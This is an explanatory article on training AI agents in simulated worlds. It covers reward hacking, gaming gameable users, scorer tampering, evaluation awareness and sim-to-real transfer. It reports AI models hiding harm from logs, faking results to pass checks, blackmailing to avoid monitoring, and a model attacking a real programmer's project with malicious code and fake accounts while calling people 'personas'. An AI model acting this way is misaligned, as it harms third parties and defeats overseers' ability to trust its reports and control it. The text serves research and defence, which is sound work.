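$$R = \begin{cases} U & \text{ordinary task} \\ S & \text{harmful request} \\ 0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U & \text{malicious instructions in a document} \end{cases}$$

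U measures how well the agent did the user's task, and the program computes it by rule. S is a safety score from AgentDoG 1.5, a language model that reads the transcript. On harmful requests, the entire reward is therefore a language model's judgment of the transcript, even though a program simulated everything that happened.

Suppose U and S can each be 0 or 1, and the agent completes an innocent task but also obeys the malicious instructions. It earns 0.5 if the judge detects this and 1 if not. An agent that safely does nothing earns 0.25.

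The judge is instructed to work out what data went where and which systems changed, although the program could report much of this directly. The simulators also already include rules that distinguish harmful actions from safe refusals. On a test set of 1,000 transcripts, the version of the judge with 4 billion parameters was right 72.4% of the time. It missed about a fifth of the unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged about a third of the safe ones (the latter calculated from the published figures).

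The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, with this reward. They also tried training it to imitate safe examples, and applying the two methods one after the other. Each column in the table shows results from a different benchmark.

| Training | Harm score on harmful requests | Safe conduct with tools | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 34.4% | 90.4% | 49.4% |
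| Imitation | 20.3 | 53.2% | 23.8% | 6.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 45.8% | 65.0% | 19.4% |
| Both | 18.0 | 59.3% | 46.8% | 22.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone made the model safer on all three safety measures, though less so than imitation. When reinforcement learning followed imitation, the model completed more ordinary tasks, but nearly twice as many attacks succeeded. On a different benchmark of ordinary tasks, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than the untrained model, so training didn't always make the model less useful. The paper doesn't report a run in which a program computed the safety score instead of the judge, so we can't tell how much the judge helped or hurt.

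A language model that simulates reactions can also act as a judge, though less visibly. When it decides how the clinic reacts to an apology, its judgment of the agent's text becomes a consequence in the simulation. The log then records that the clinic agreed to wait, and the reward program treats this like any other fact. The shopping experiments with hindsight avoided a similar problem by hiding the conversation from the simulator. That is harder here because the simulator has to read the email to write the clinic's reply.

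A developer can test whether the simulator is rewarding the AI's prose rather than its conduct by rerunning an episode with the same actions at the same times but reworded emails. Some change in the score is legitimate, since a rude email can lose a real customer. But the simulator fails the test if a more moving apology regularly cancels the penalty for a broken promise.

### What can developers check?

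Some errors break invariants, which are rules that must hold in any state. For example, the stock can't fall below zero, one part can't be in two places, and an open promise can't close without a delivery or the clinic's consent. In Trace2Env, a system built by Long and colleagues, a language model proposes each change to the state, and a separate program tests it on a copy before accepting it. Checks like these catch impossible states but miss errors that are plausible, such as a clinic that happens to have a spare part whenever the agent breaks a promise.

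One way to test a simulator is to have an agent act in it and then repeat the same actions in the real system. Long and colleagues did this with two text games. More of the actions remained valid in the real games when the agent had used Trace2Env than when it had used a simulator that relied on an ordinary prompt. For single steps in other environments, they compared the simulator's responses with real ones, but the language model GPT-5.2 scored the comparison, so that measure also depends on a judge.

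A firm can replay a copy of its booking system, but a language model has to simulate its customers. The firm could compare the simulated clinic's responses with past correspondence, for instance by checking how many real customers accepted a late delivery. But old records provide little evidence about conduct the firm has never tried, and many firms will have few records of selling a customer's reserved part to someone else.

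Realism is a poor substitute for these comparisons. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a simulator that works from one that resembles its target. It also describes a score based on whether a language model can tell real environments from synthetic ones. A simulator could score well by giving believable replies and still get the state wrong, as GLM-5 often did.

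Developers can also run the same actions through simulators built on different models and examine the cases where they disagree. For training, the most important disagreements are about which action scores higher, since two simulators can differ on many details and still both give keeping the promise the higher score. Agreement can mislead, because different models can make the same error and a majority vote can then repeat it. In the equipment example from *EnvSimBench*, four models invented the same wrong status. In another, three models rejected valid wildlife sightings because they wrongly treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid.

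Given these results, it seems safer to let code track the stock, the money and the promises, and to use a language model only to write people's messages. The designer could choose the clinic's reaction at random, using rates estimated from real records, and have the model write a matching email. The agent then couldn't improve its chances by writing a more touching apology, but it also couldn't learn when a good apology would have helped with a real clinic.

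## How can agents game an environment that scores consequences?

Even a simulator that tracks every part and payment correctly can reward bad conduct. The agent's score depends on what the program counts, and training favours anything that raises it, including tricks the designer never thought of. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward reduces very different behaviours to the same number. The supplier's agent might score 300 for a week either by treating everyone well or by hiding the damage, and training tends to find whichever is easier.

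Agents can exploit gaps in what the program measures, mistakes in the simulator, people who are easy to steer, or the scoring machinery.

### Harm that the program doesn't count

If the score omits some harms, the agent has a reason to move harm to where nobody measures it. Suppose the program counts missed appointments at one clinic but not at a smaller clinic across town. The agent can keep its promise to the first clinic by taking a part set aside for the second. It can also ship a worn part that will fail only after the simulated week ends.

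Heavier penalties don't stop an agent from hiding harm, because they apply only to harm that is logged. For example, a harmful act might earn the agent 10 points and add 4 units of harm to the log. With a penalty of 3 points per unit, the act scores 10 − 12 = −2, while a harmless act scores 6. If the agent commits the harmful act but keeps the harm out of the log, at a loss of 1 point, it scores 10 − 1 = 9 whatever the penalty.

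| Act | Score at weight 3 | Score at weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, logged | −2 | −14 |
| Harmless | 6 | 6 |
| Harmful, hidden | 9 | 9 |

Training ranks the act with hidden harm first, although it would score −3 at the lower weight, the worst of the three, if the program counted that harm. Doubling the weight lowers the score for logged harm but leaves the score for hidden harm unchanged. An agent that has been causing harm openly then gains 23 points by hiding it, compared with 11 at the lower weight.

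The weight starts to matter again if the program detects some of the hidden harm. With a weight of w and a probability q of detection, the hidden act scores 9 − 4wq on average, so the harmless act is better if

$$q > \frac{3}{4w}$$

At a weight of 3, the program has to detect more than 25% of hidden harm, and at a weight of 6, more than 12.5%. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for patchy detection, but not for a total lack of it. A heavy penalty also makes the agent more timid, like the supplier that turns clinics away rather than risk breaking a promise.

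Another remedy is to measure more. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that generates customer-service tasks for training, compares the entire final database with the correct one, except for technical details such as timestamps. An agent that fulfils a request but damages another customer's record fails the task. This works because every task has a known correct end state, which nobody could specify for the supplier's whole week. The comparison also misses any harm the database doesn't represent.

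### Finding the simulator's mistakes

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines precisely when a simulator's errors can mislead training. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round:

$$J_{\text{world}}(\pi) > J_{\text{world}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

Here J is a policy's average total reward. The overly forgiving clinics described earlier can cause such a reversal when π is the policy of keeping the promise and π′ is the policy of selling the part and apologising.

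The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies. The exceptions are simulators in which policies rank exactly as they do in the real world, and simulators that give every policy the same score, which are useless for training. Reversals can still occur when the agent is limited to a short list of policies.

The proof shows that a reversed pair of policies exists, but training may never reach them, or the difference between them may be too small to matter. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead rewards can count for a weaker form of safety to hold. This limit conflicts with the earlier argument that episodes should be long because feedback improves when raters see further ahead.

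Agents can exploit simulated people in this way too. In *LOGIGEN*, a language model plays the customers, and the researchers tested different temperatures, a setting that controls how much the model's replies vary. Agents trained with highly predictable customers earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than agents trained with varied customers, but they did worse on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. The paper suggests that this is because an agent can learn phrases that draw extra hints or favourable replies from one particular model. A program computed the reward from the database, without a judge, but that did not prevent the problem.

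### Customers who are easy to please

An agent can exploit people's weaknesses even in a perfect simulator, because some real people approve of things that harm them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, call such users "gameable". They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the predicted satisfaction of simulated users, half of whom were gameable. They then had a separate language model rate how harmful the replies were, and compared the replies to gameable users with those to other users.

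The study used three environments. In Therapy Talk, the chatbot counsels people with ongoing problems such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, people ask a general assistant whether to take up a harmful habit. In the third, people ask political questions, and those who can be gamed want the chatbot to agree with them. One trained chatbot told an aspiring fashion model to "go for it" and start smoking to stay thin, but suggested relaxation exercises to a stressed new parent who had asked for healthy alternatives.

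| Environment | Chatbot's role | Sign that a user is gameable | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Therapist | Stated in the prompt | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | General assistant | Writing style only | +0.81 |
| Political questions | General assistant | Writing style only | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments.

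In Therapy Talk, the protection came from earlier safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. Safety training had made harmful encouragement rare, so reinforcement learning had little of it to strengthen, and the models could still earn high ratings in harmless ways, such as by asking users questions. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison in the other environments, but the larger chat models' safety training didn't prevent exploitation there.

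To find out why the direction changed, the researchers made Action Advice more like Therapy Talk one step at a time. Giving the chatbot a therapist's role alone removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation. The results came close to those in Therapy Talk only after the researchers also stated users' vulnerability in the prompt and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing that someone wants approval and taking advantage of it.

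Testing the models before training would not have revealed the danger. Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began by treating gameable users and other users alike. The 4-billion model continued to do so for about half of its training, but ended up exploiting gameable users more than the two smallest Qwen models did. Most existing safety benchmarks didn't predict exploitation either, and a sycophancy test did so reliably only in Action Advice.

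All of these models are small by current standards, and correlations across 11 models from several families can't separate the effect of size from that of their other differences. The reward was also a predicted rating, which is easier to game than a delivery record. But an outcome reward can be gamed in a similar way when the log records what people accept, such as a clinic's agreement to a later date. If some simulated managers agree to anything under pressure, the agent can learn to break its promises only to them, and the log won't record a breach. Counting missed appointments whether or not the manager agreed to the delay would remove part of that incentive.

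### Tampering with the score

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes interfering with a scorer from satisfying a check that is too weak. The supplier's agent would be interfering if it edited the delivery record, and satisfying a weak check if it shipped an empty box that the program counted as a delivery.

Agents may change the scorer if they can. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gave a coding model permission to edit the tests of its work, and during training the model learned to replace them with tests that always passed. The paper notes that withholding the permission is generally simpler than trying to correct the model.

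Weak checks are harder to eliminate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly, such as searching system records or processing data. One task was to train a small predictive model and report how well it worked. An agent read the checking program, found that it never opened the predictive model, and submitted an empty file with invented results. In its reasoning, the agent described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Agents gave some kind of explicit rationale in 72% of the hacking episodes.

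Hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model, hacked 0.6% of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the test's scorer.

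### Will agents ignore a shortcut if told to?

Agents take some shortcuts far more often than one would expect from Thaman's figures. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that seven leading agents took them in 57.1% of runs. The tasks have no moral content, since the agents only predict values from tables of artificial data.

In one task, many rows of a table come from the same source, such as one device. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a source's past values instead of learning a pattern that works for new sources. This improves the public score but doesn't help on a hidden test, where every source is new.

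In half of the runs, the instructions included a rule against relying on leaked, duplicated or overlapping data. The rule reduced the rate at which agents took the shortcut from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of this reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8 points. In a further experiment, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to assess whether each attempt was valid as they recorded it. The rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

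The figure for runs without the rule may overstate the misconduct. In those runs, agents were told to get the best public score and not to use the test answers directly, but they weren't told whether they could look up past values from the same source, so an agent could reasonably think this was allowed. Agents in the runs with the rule didn't have that excuse. In most of the runs that the judges agreed were hacks, six of the seven agents had also named the shortcut or questioned their method before submitting the result.

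The tests did not change the agents' weights, so they measured a tendency the agents already had. Training on the public score would presumably strengthen that tendency. A rule against selling reserved stock may therefore do little to restrain the supplier if the rule appears only in the instructions and the score rewards the sale.

### How one hack can spread

A supplier's agent that learns to falsify delivery records may also become less trustworthy in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this by replicating earlier Anthropic work. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so a correct program would fail and a hack could pass. The instructions hinted at the available hacks.

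The researchers then measured misconduct unrelated to coding. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also held conversations designed to bring out deception and cooperation with harmful requests. A higher combined score means worse conduct.

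| Training | Did the model learn to hack? | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed environment | Yes | Increased, to 0.25–0.36 across runs |
| Same environment with the flaws repaired | No | Stayed low |
| Flawed environment, with a prompt permitting the hack | Yes | About as low as without hacking |
| Documents approving of hacking, then the flawed environment | Yes | Increased further, to 0.37–0.55 across runs |

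In the flawed environment, misconduct rose at about the same point in training as hacking did. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny think the model had already learned from its pretraining text to associate reward hacking with other bad conduct. Rewarding a hack strengthens whatever in the model produced it. If that includes a general tendency to act like someone who cheats, the model becomes more likely to misbehave elsewhere.

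This would explain why permission to hack helps. In one version, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to hack, but hacking no longer meant defying its developers, so training was less likely to strengthen a tendency to cheat.

The researchers hoped to get the same benefit by giving the model documents before this training. They generated about 56,000 that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to discover flaws. The model came to describe hacking favorably, even when challenged, and to approve of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than the model that had not been given the documents.

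Another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model had not already made. After learning to hack, that model did give more consequentialist reasons in moral dilemmas. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones, at least at this scale. This is a warning for developers who want to teach moral reasons before rewarding conduct, because what a model says about a practice may poorly predict how it will change when training rewards that practice.

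The experiment used one model and one environment, and another replication found no measurable benefit from permissive prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common interventions can hide wider misconduct until a trigger appears in the context, so the model could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave.

Giving the agent permission to game its score is also an awkward remedy in a moral environment. A coding model that cheats a faulty test harms nobody, but the supplier's agent may game its score by deceiving the clinic. Telling it that deception is acceptable in this exercise might limit how far the behaviour spreads, but the agent would still be practising what the training is meant to prevent. Repairing the environment so that deception no longer raises the score avoids both problems.

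### Which defences work?

The clearest improvement is to keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach. In Thaman's benchmark, it runs outside the agent's workspace, recalculates results from hidden data, and checks a record of every command and file the agent used. Simple repairs, such as removing access to the scoring program's files, cut hacking by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the agents still completed as many tasks.

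For the supplier, the simulated courier should record deliveries in a log that the agent can't edit or add to. This prevents tampering but doesn't address a worn part or a manager who agrees to everything. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never hacked the standard tasks hacked harder ones more often, so an agent that behaves well in easy weeks may still cheat in harder ones.

Held-out measurements can reveal some of what a protected log misses. The designer trains on one set of measures and keeps others out of the reward, such as whether the part still works a month later or whether the clinic orders again. If the training score rises while the held-out measures get worse, the agent is probably gaming the score. In *BAITBENCH*'s classification task, the median drop from the public test to the hidden one was 25 percentage points in runs that judges classed as hacking and half a point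 in the rest. The judges had seen the hidden results, so this is only a check that their verdicts make sense, but a developer would be unlikely to miss a gap that wide.

A measure stops being held out once the developer adds it to the reward. It also becomes less useful if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the system scores well on it, because those adjustments also fit the system to the measure.

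Varied environments, like the varied customers in *LOGIGEN*, make it harder for an agent to exploit a single peculiarity. The designer can also vary what the program measures. In the hidden-harm example, suppose the program checks for the harm in a random three weeks out of ten and always finds it when it checks. At a weight of 3, this 30% detection rate is above the 25% threshold, so the harmless act becomes the better choice. The agent must not be able to tell which weeks are checked, or it may learn to behave well only in those weeks. Variety also helps little if every environment leaves out the same harm. The gameable-user study shows that a model can be safe in one setting and exploitative in a similar-looking one.

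Auditing the highest-scoring episodes helps find successful hacks because they earn high scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes contain hidden harm and score 9, while the others are harmless and score 6. An auditor who reads 50 episodes at random would find about two or three of the harmful ones, but reading the 50 highest-scoring episodes would reveal them all. Real scores vary for many other reasons, so the advantage would be smaller. This kind of audit would also miss an agent whose hidden harm earns it only an average score.

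Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) observe in *SimHack* that loopholes get harder to close as training environments become more complex, and that intervening during training gives models an incentive to disguise their hacking. They propose predicting, before a full training run begins, when hacking will take over, so that developers can choose a less risky set-up. Using a few smaller runs on coding tasks, their method predicted the typical onset of hacking with an error of about 11%. It applies to hacking that developers can already detect, so it wouldn't help with harm that isn't measured.

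When an auditor finds a hack, the safest response is probably to repair the environment and restart from a copy of the model saved before the hacking began. Subtracting points for each hack the auditor notices takes less work, but it rewards the agent for hacks the auditor misses.

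## Does good conduct in simulation carry over to deployment?

Even if the designer has closed the loopholes and the supplier's agent keeps its promises in every simulated week, it could still misbehave at a real firm. The firm may work differently from the simulation, so a habit that was harmless in training does damage there. Or the agent may act differently, because during training it recognised a test or believed that the clinic didn't exist. Simulating couriers and customers more accurately would help with the first problem, but would do little about an agent that keeps its word only when it thinks someone is grading it.

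### When a pass in simulation becomes a real failure

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured the gap between simulation and reality for AI agents that control devices in a home. They call it a false clearance when the simulator passes an action that then fails in the real home, and they define the risk as

$$\text{FCR} = \Pr(\text{fails in deployment} \mid \text{passes in simulation})$$

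In one experiment, researchers sent the same commands to a simulator and to real lights, using a camera to monitor the lights. The simulator passed all 240 trials. The number of false clearances depended on what counted as success.

| Test of success | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| Light is in the right state after everything settles | 0 |
| Home's software reports the right state when checked | 20 |
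| Camera sees the right state when checked | 42 |

The failures that the camera caught lasted less than a second, and a lamp that goes off a moment late harms nobody. Zhan and colleagues chose lights for that reason, but they have heaters and similar devices in mind. With the supplier, the same problem can last for days. The booking system may show the part as shipped on Thursday while the van sits in traffic until Monday. A simulation that checks only whether the part eventually arrives would pass a delivery that broke the promise.

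A second simulator didn't help. Its verdict matched the first simulator's whenever both produced one, so a developer who treated it as an independent check would have learned nothing about the 42 failures. Past measurements on real devices were more useful. The researchers used them to build a risk profile, then used the profile to predict failures in a set-up they had held back, where a door sensor switches on a lamp. The profile beat a simple baseline in all 11 test sessions, but in the last eight, a plain table of each device's past delays usually did better than the profile.

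The figures apply to one home. At two other sites, the devices confirmed each action before reporting it, and the researchers found no false clearances in reported or settled states. The 17.5% failure rate for lights is therefore no basis for estimating how often a week that goes well for a simulated supplier would go badly for a real one. That estimate would require measurements at real suppliers.

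### Suspecting a test, or believing nobody is real

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, tends to inflate test results because a model that suspects a grader may behave better than it otherwise would. Simulation awareness is a model's belief that the people, services or effects it encounters are not real. A model with this belief may treat a fictional clinic worse than a real one, which can make its test results look worse than its conduct in deployment.

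There is some direct evidence that models behave better when they believe they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario described earlier. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The review *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar result for covert misconduct, which became more common when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test.

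*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard could both raise suspicion and prompt caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but still carried out the risky instruction.

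If suspicion does cause the difference, the effect on a test depends on how common suspicion is. With a for the share of episodes in which the model suspects a test, the overall rate of misconduct is

$$m = a\,m_{\text{suspects}} + (1 - a)\,m_{\text{doesn't}}$$

At the two rates above, if the model suspected a test in 60% of test episodes but in 1% of real ones, it would misbehave in 30% of test episodes and about 39% of real ones.

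### The model that attacked real people

A security incident in July 2026 shows the danger of discounting bad test results because the model thought it was in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was evaluating the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model went outside its assigned target and attempted a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people use. It submitted the code to a real programmer's project and created several fake accounts to pressure the programmer into accepting it. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

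The Institute's researchers examined the incident in November. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it sincerely believed the programmer was part of the exercise. The model had been continuing from a summary of earlier work, and they added up to 16 statements to that summary indicating that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model carry on, with simulated replies from the internet, or asked it directly about the programmer.

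With about four of the statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 added, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments that the programmer was simulated were poor. Most often, it argued that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion encouraged it, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

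A model trying to finish a job may therefore use the belief that nobody is real as an excuse, and it can do the same in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found simulation awareness at a rate of 0.76% in the company's internal use of its models. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated.

They then ran 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks are.

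| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
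| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The 0% result is more reassuring for Opus 5.5 than for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Anthropic's later models look much better than Mythos 5, but they were far more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better values.

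The opposite doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra, which might have attacked less if it had believed its targets were real. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The Institute's separate report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), allows for this possibility but also suggests that the model may have used the simulation to justify attacks it would have made anyway. In either case, the attacks went outside its instructions.

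### What an agent can learn from a world that looks simulated

Training in simulation makes these problems worse in one respect, because every rewarded episode is simulated. Three policies for the supplier show what the reward can and can't correct.

| Policy | Score in training | Likely conduct at a real firm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every promise | 300 | Keeps its promise |
| Keep promises if the week looks simulated | 300 | Sells the part |
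| Sell the part if the clinic looks simulated | −100 | Keeps its promise, unless it takes the clinic for a fiction |

Rewarding an agent for outcomes discourages it from excusing harm because nobody in the simulation is real. Missed appointments in a simulated clinic's log lower the agent's reward whatever it believes about them, so an agent that dismisses the clinic as fictional loses points and learns to stop doing so. Training that rewards only finishing the task would not discourage this excuse and might even strengthen it.

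The first two policies in the table earn the same reward, so which one the agent learns depends on what the model was like before this training and on how obvious the signs of simulation are. Surface details can matter a lot. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude, apparently because its safety training was partly tied to that name.

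A designer could tell the agent that the firm is real in some weeks and simulated in others, and score its conduct the same way in both. The agent would learn to ignore that label, but it could still rely on signs the designer hadn't noticed, such as customers who always answer within a second.

Developers who retrain a model until it passes their tests may end up with one that behaves well or one that recognises the tests. METR (2026) made this point after examining GPT-5.6 Sol, saying it would worry more if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks pre-release tests can't establish which has happened unless the testers have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

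### Is it the task or the setting that looks fake?

A model can recognise a test from the environment, for example because the tools return implausible results, or from the task, because few real users would ask for it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) separates these two cues.

Researchers built a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by studying how the real one sends requests and manages its tools. They extracted the tasks from records of their own staff using the real assistant and ran them again in the simulation, which gave them real and simulated versions of the same ordinary work. Finally, they ran scenarios in which a model has an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

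The researchers showed models two records of ordinary work, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the simulated environment was fairly convincing. But every model they tested this way judged the sabotage scenarios to be tests more often than real work. The same software produced those scenarios and the simulated ordinary work, so the tasks themselves were suspicious.

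Models also sometimes suggested, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Across the scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 17.1% when it reasoned. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they note that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

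A moral training environment has this problem by design. Suppose half of the simulated weeks contain a dilemma like the clinic's, but only one real week in a thousand does. An agent that initially considers simulation and reality equally likely should conclude from the dilemma alone that the odds are 500 to 1 in favour of a simulation. If the designer cuts dilemmas to one simulated week in twenty, the odds are still 50 to 1, however realistic the simulated couriers and emails are.

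Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task is harmless if the same tasks occur in deployment, because the model will be just as suspicious there. An agent that mistakes a real dilemma for a test would then keep its promise to the real clinic. But this protects the clinic only as long as the agent keeps making the mistake, and a supplier's agent might stop making it after getting to know its firm over several months.

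### Making simulated settings more realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of making tests harder for a model to recognise. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the users and software around the model under test.

In critique refinement, the simulator model writes four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the model under test identifies what makes each version look like a test, and the simulator rewrites each one in response. After two rounds of this, the copy picks the most realistic version, and the episode continues from there. The other method, for programming tasks, runs the model under test inside software that real users run, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions match those in deployment.

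To measure realism, the researchers showed the model pairs of records, one from a test and one real, and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it chose the test record. A perfect simulation would score about 50%.

| Model | General tests, before | After critique refinement | Programming tests, before | Inside real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
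| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the methods worked better than using either alone, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still tell most tests from real use when asked. They may again have been relying partly on the type of task, since the researchers compared staged ethical dilemmas mainly with ordinary conversations. The figures also overstate how often a model would act on this knowledge, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question while working.

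Greater realism also changed which kinds of misconduct appeared. In the cruder tests, a simulated user would announce a harmful plan and Sonnet 4.6 would refuse. In the more realistic ones, the harm emerged gradually during routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's overall misconduct score fell. Much of its earlier misconduct was drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic tests lacked the blunt provocations that had triggered them.

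In the supplier's training weeks, the agent faces an obvious moral test when a second buyer offers to pay double for a part that the screen marks as reserved. At a real firm, the part might be sold through a series of small steps, such as a changed priority on Tuesday and a merged order on Wednesday. An agent that has learned only to resist the obvious offer may not notice that these steps give the reserved part to another buyer.

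### Replaying real conversations

Another way to avoid artificial cues is to start from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

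The method takes a random sample of conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message. OpenAI's new, unreleased model writes the next reply. Another language model, following fixed instructions, checks each reply for 20 kinds of misconduct, including forbidden content and deceiving users about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind of misconduct is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The same checks on real conversations with the released model show whether the forecast was right.

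For kinds of misconduct whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only some of these kinds of misconduct. For those, the method was correct 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, close to chance.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate highly, though, because some kinds of misconduct are far more common than others. A harder test is to compare the replay method with a forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay method was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer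 most needs to know about.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations. This kept the model and the users the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay system, which accounted for most of the large errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

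Replayed conversations hardly looked like tests. A copy of GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of standard test episodes as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In tests of conduct, the model's reasoning mentioned such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. On these and one further measure, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had begun itself. An older model's replies might look odd to a newer model when presented as its own.

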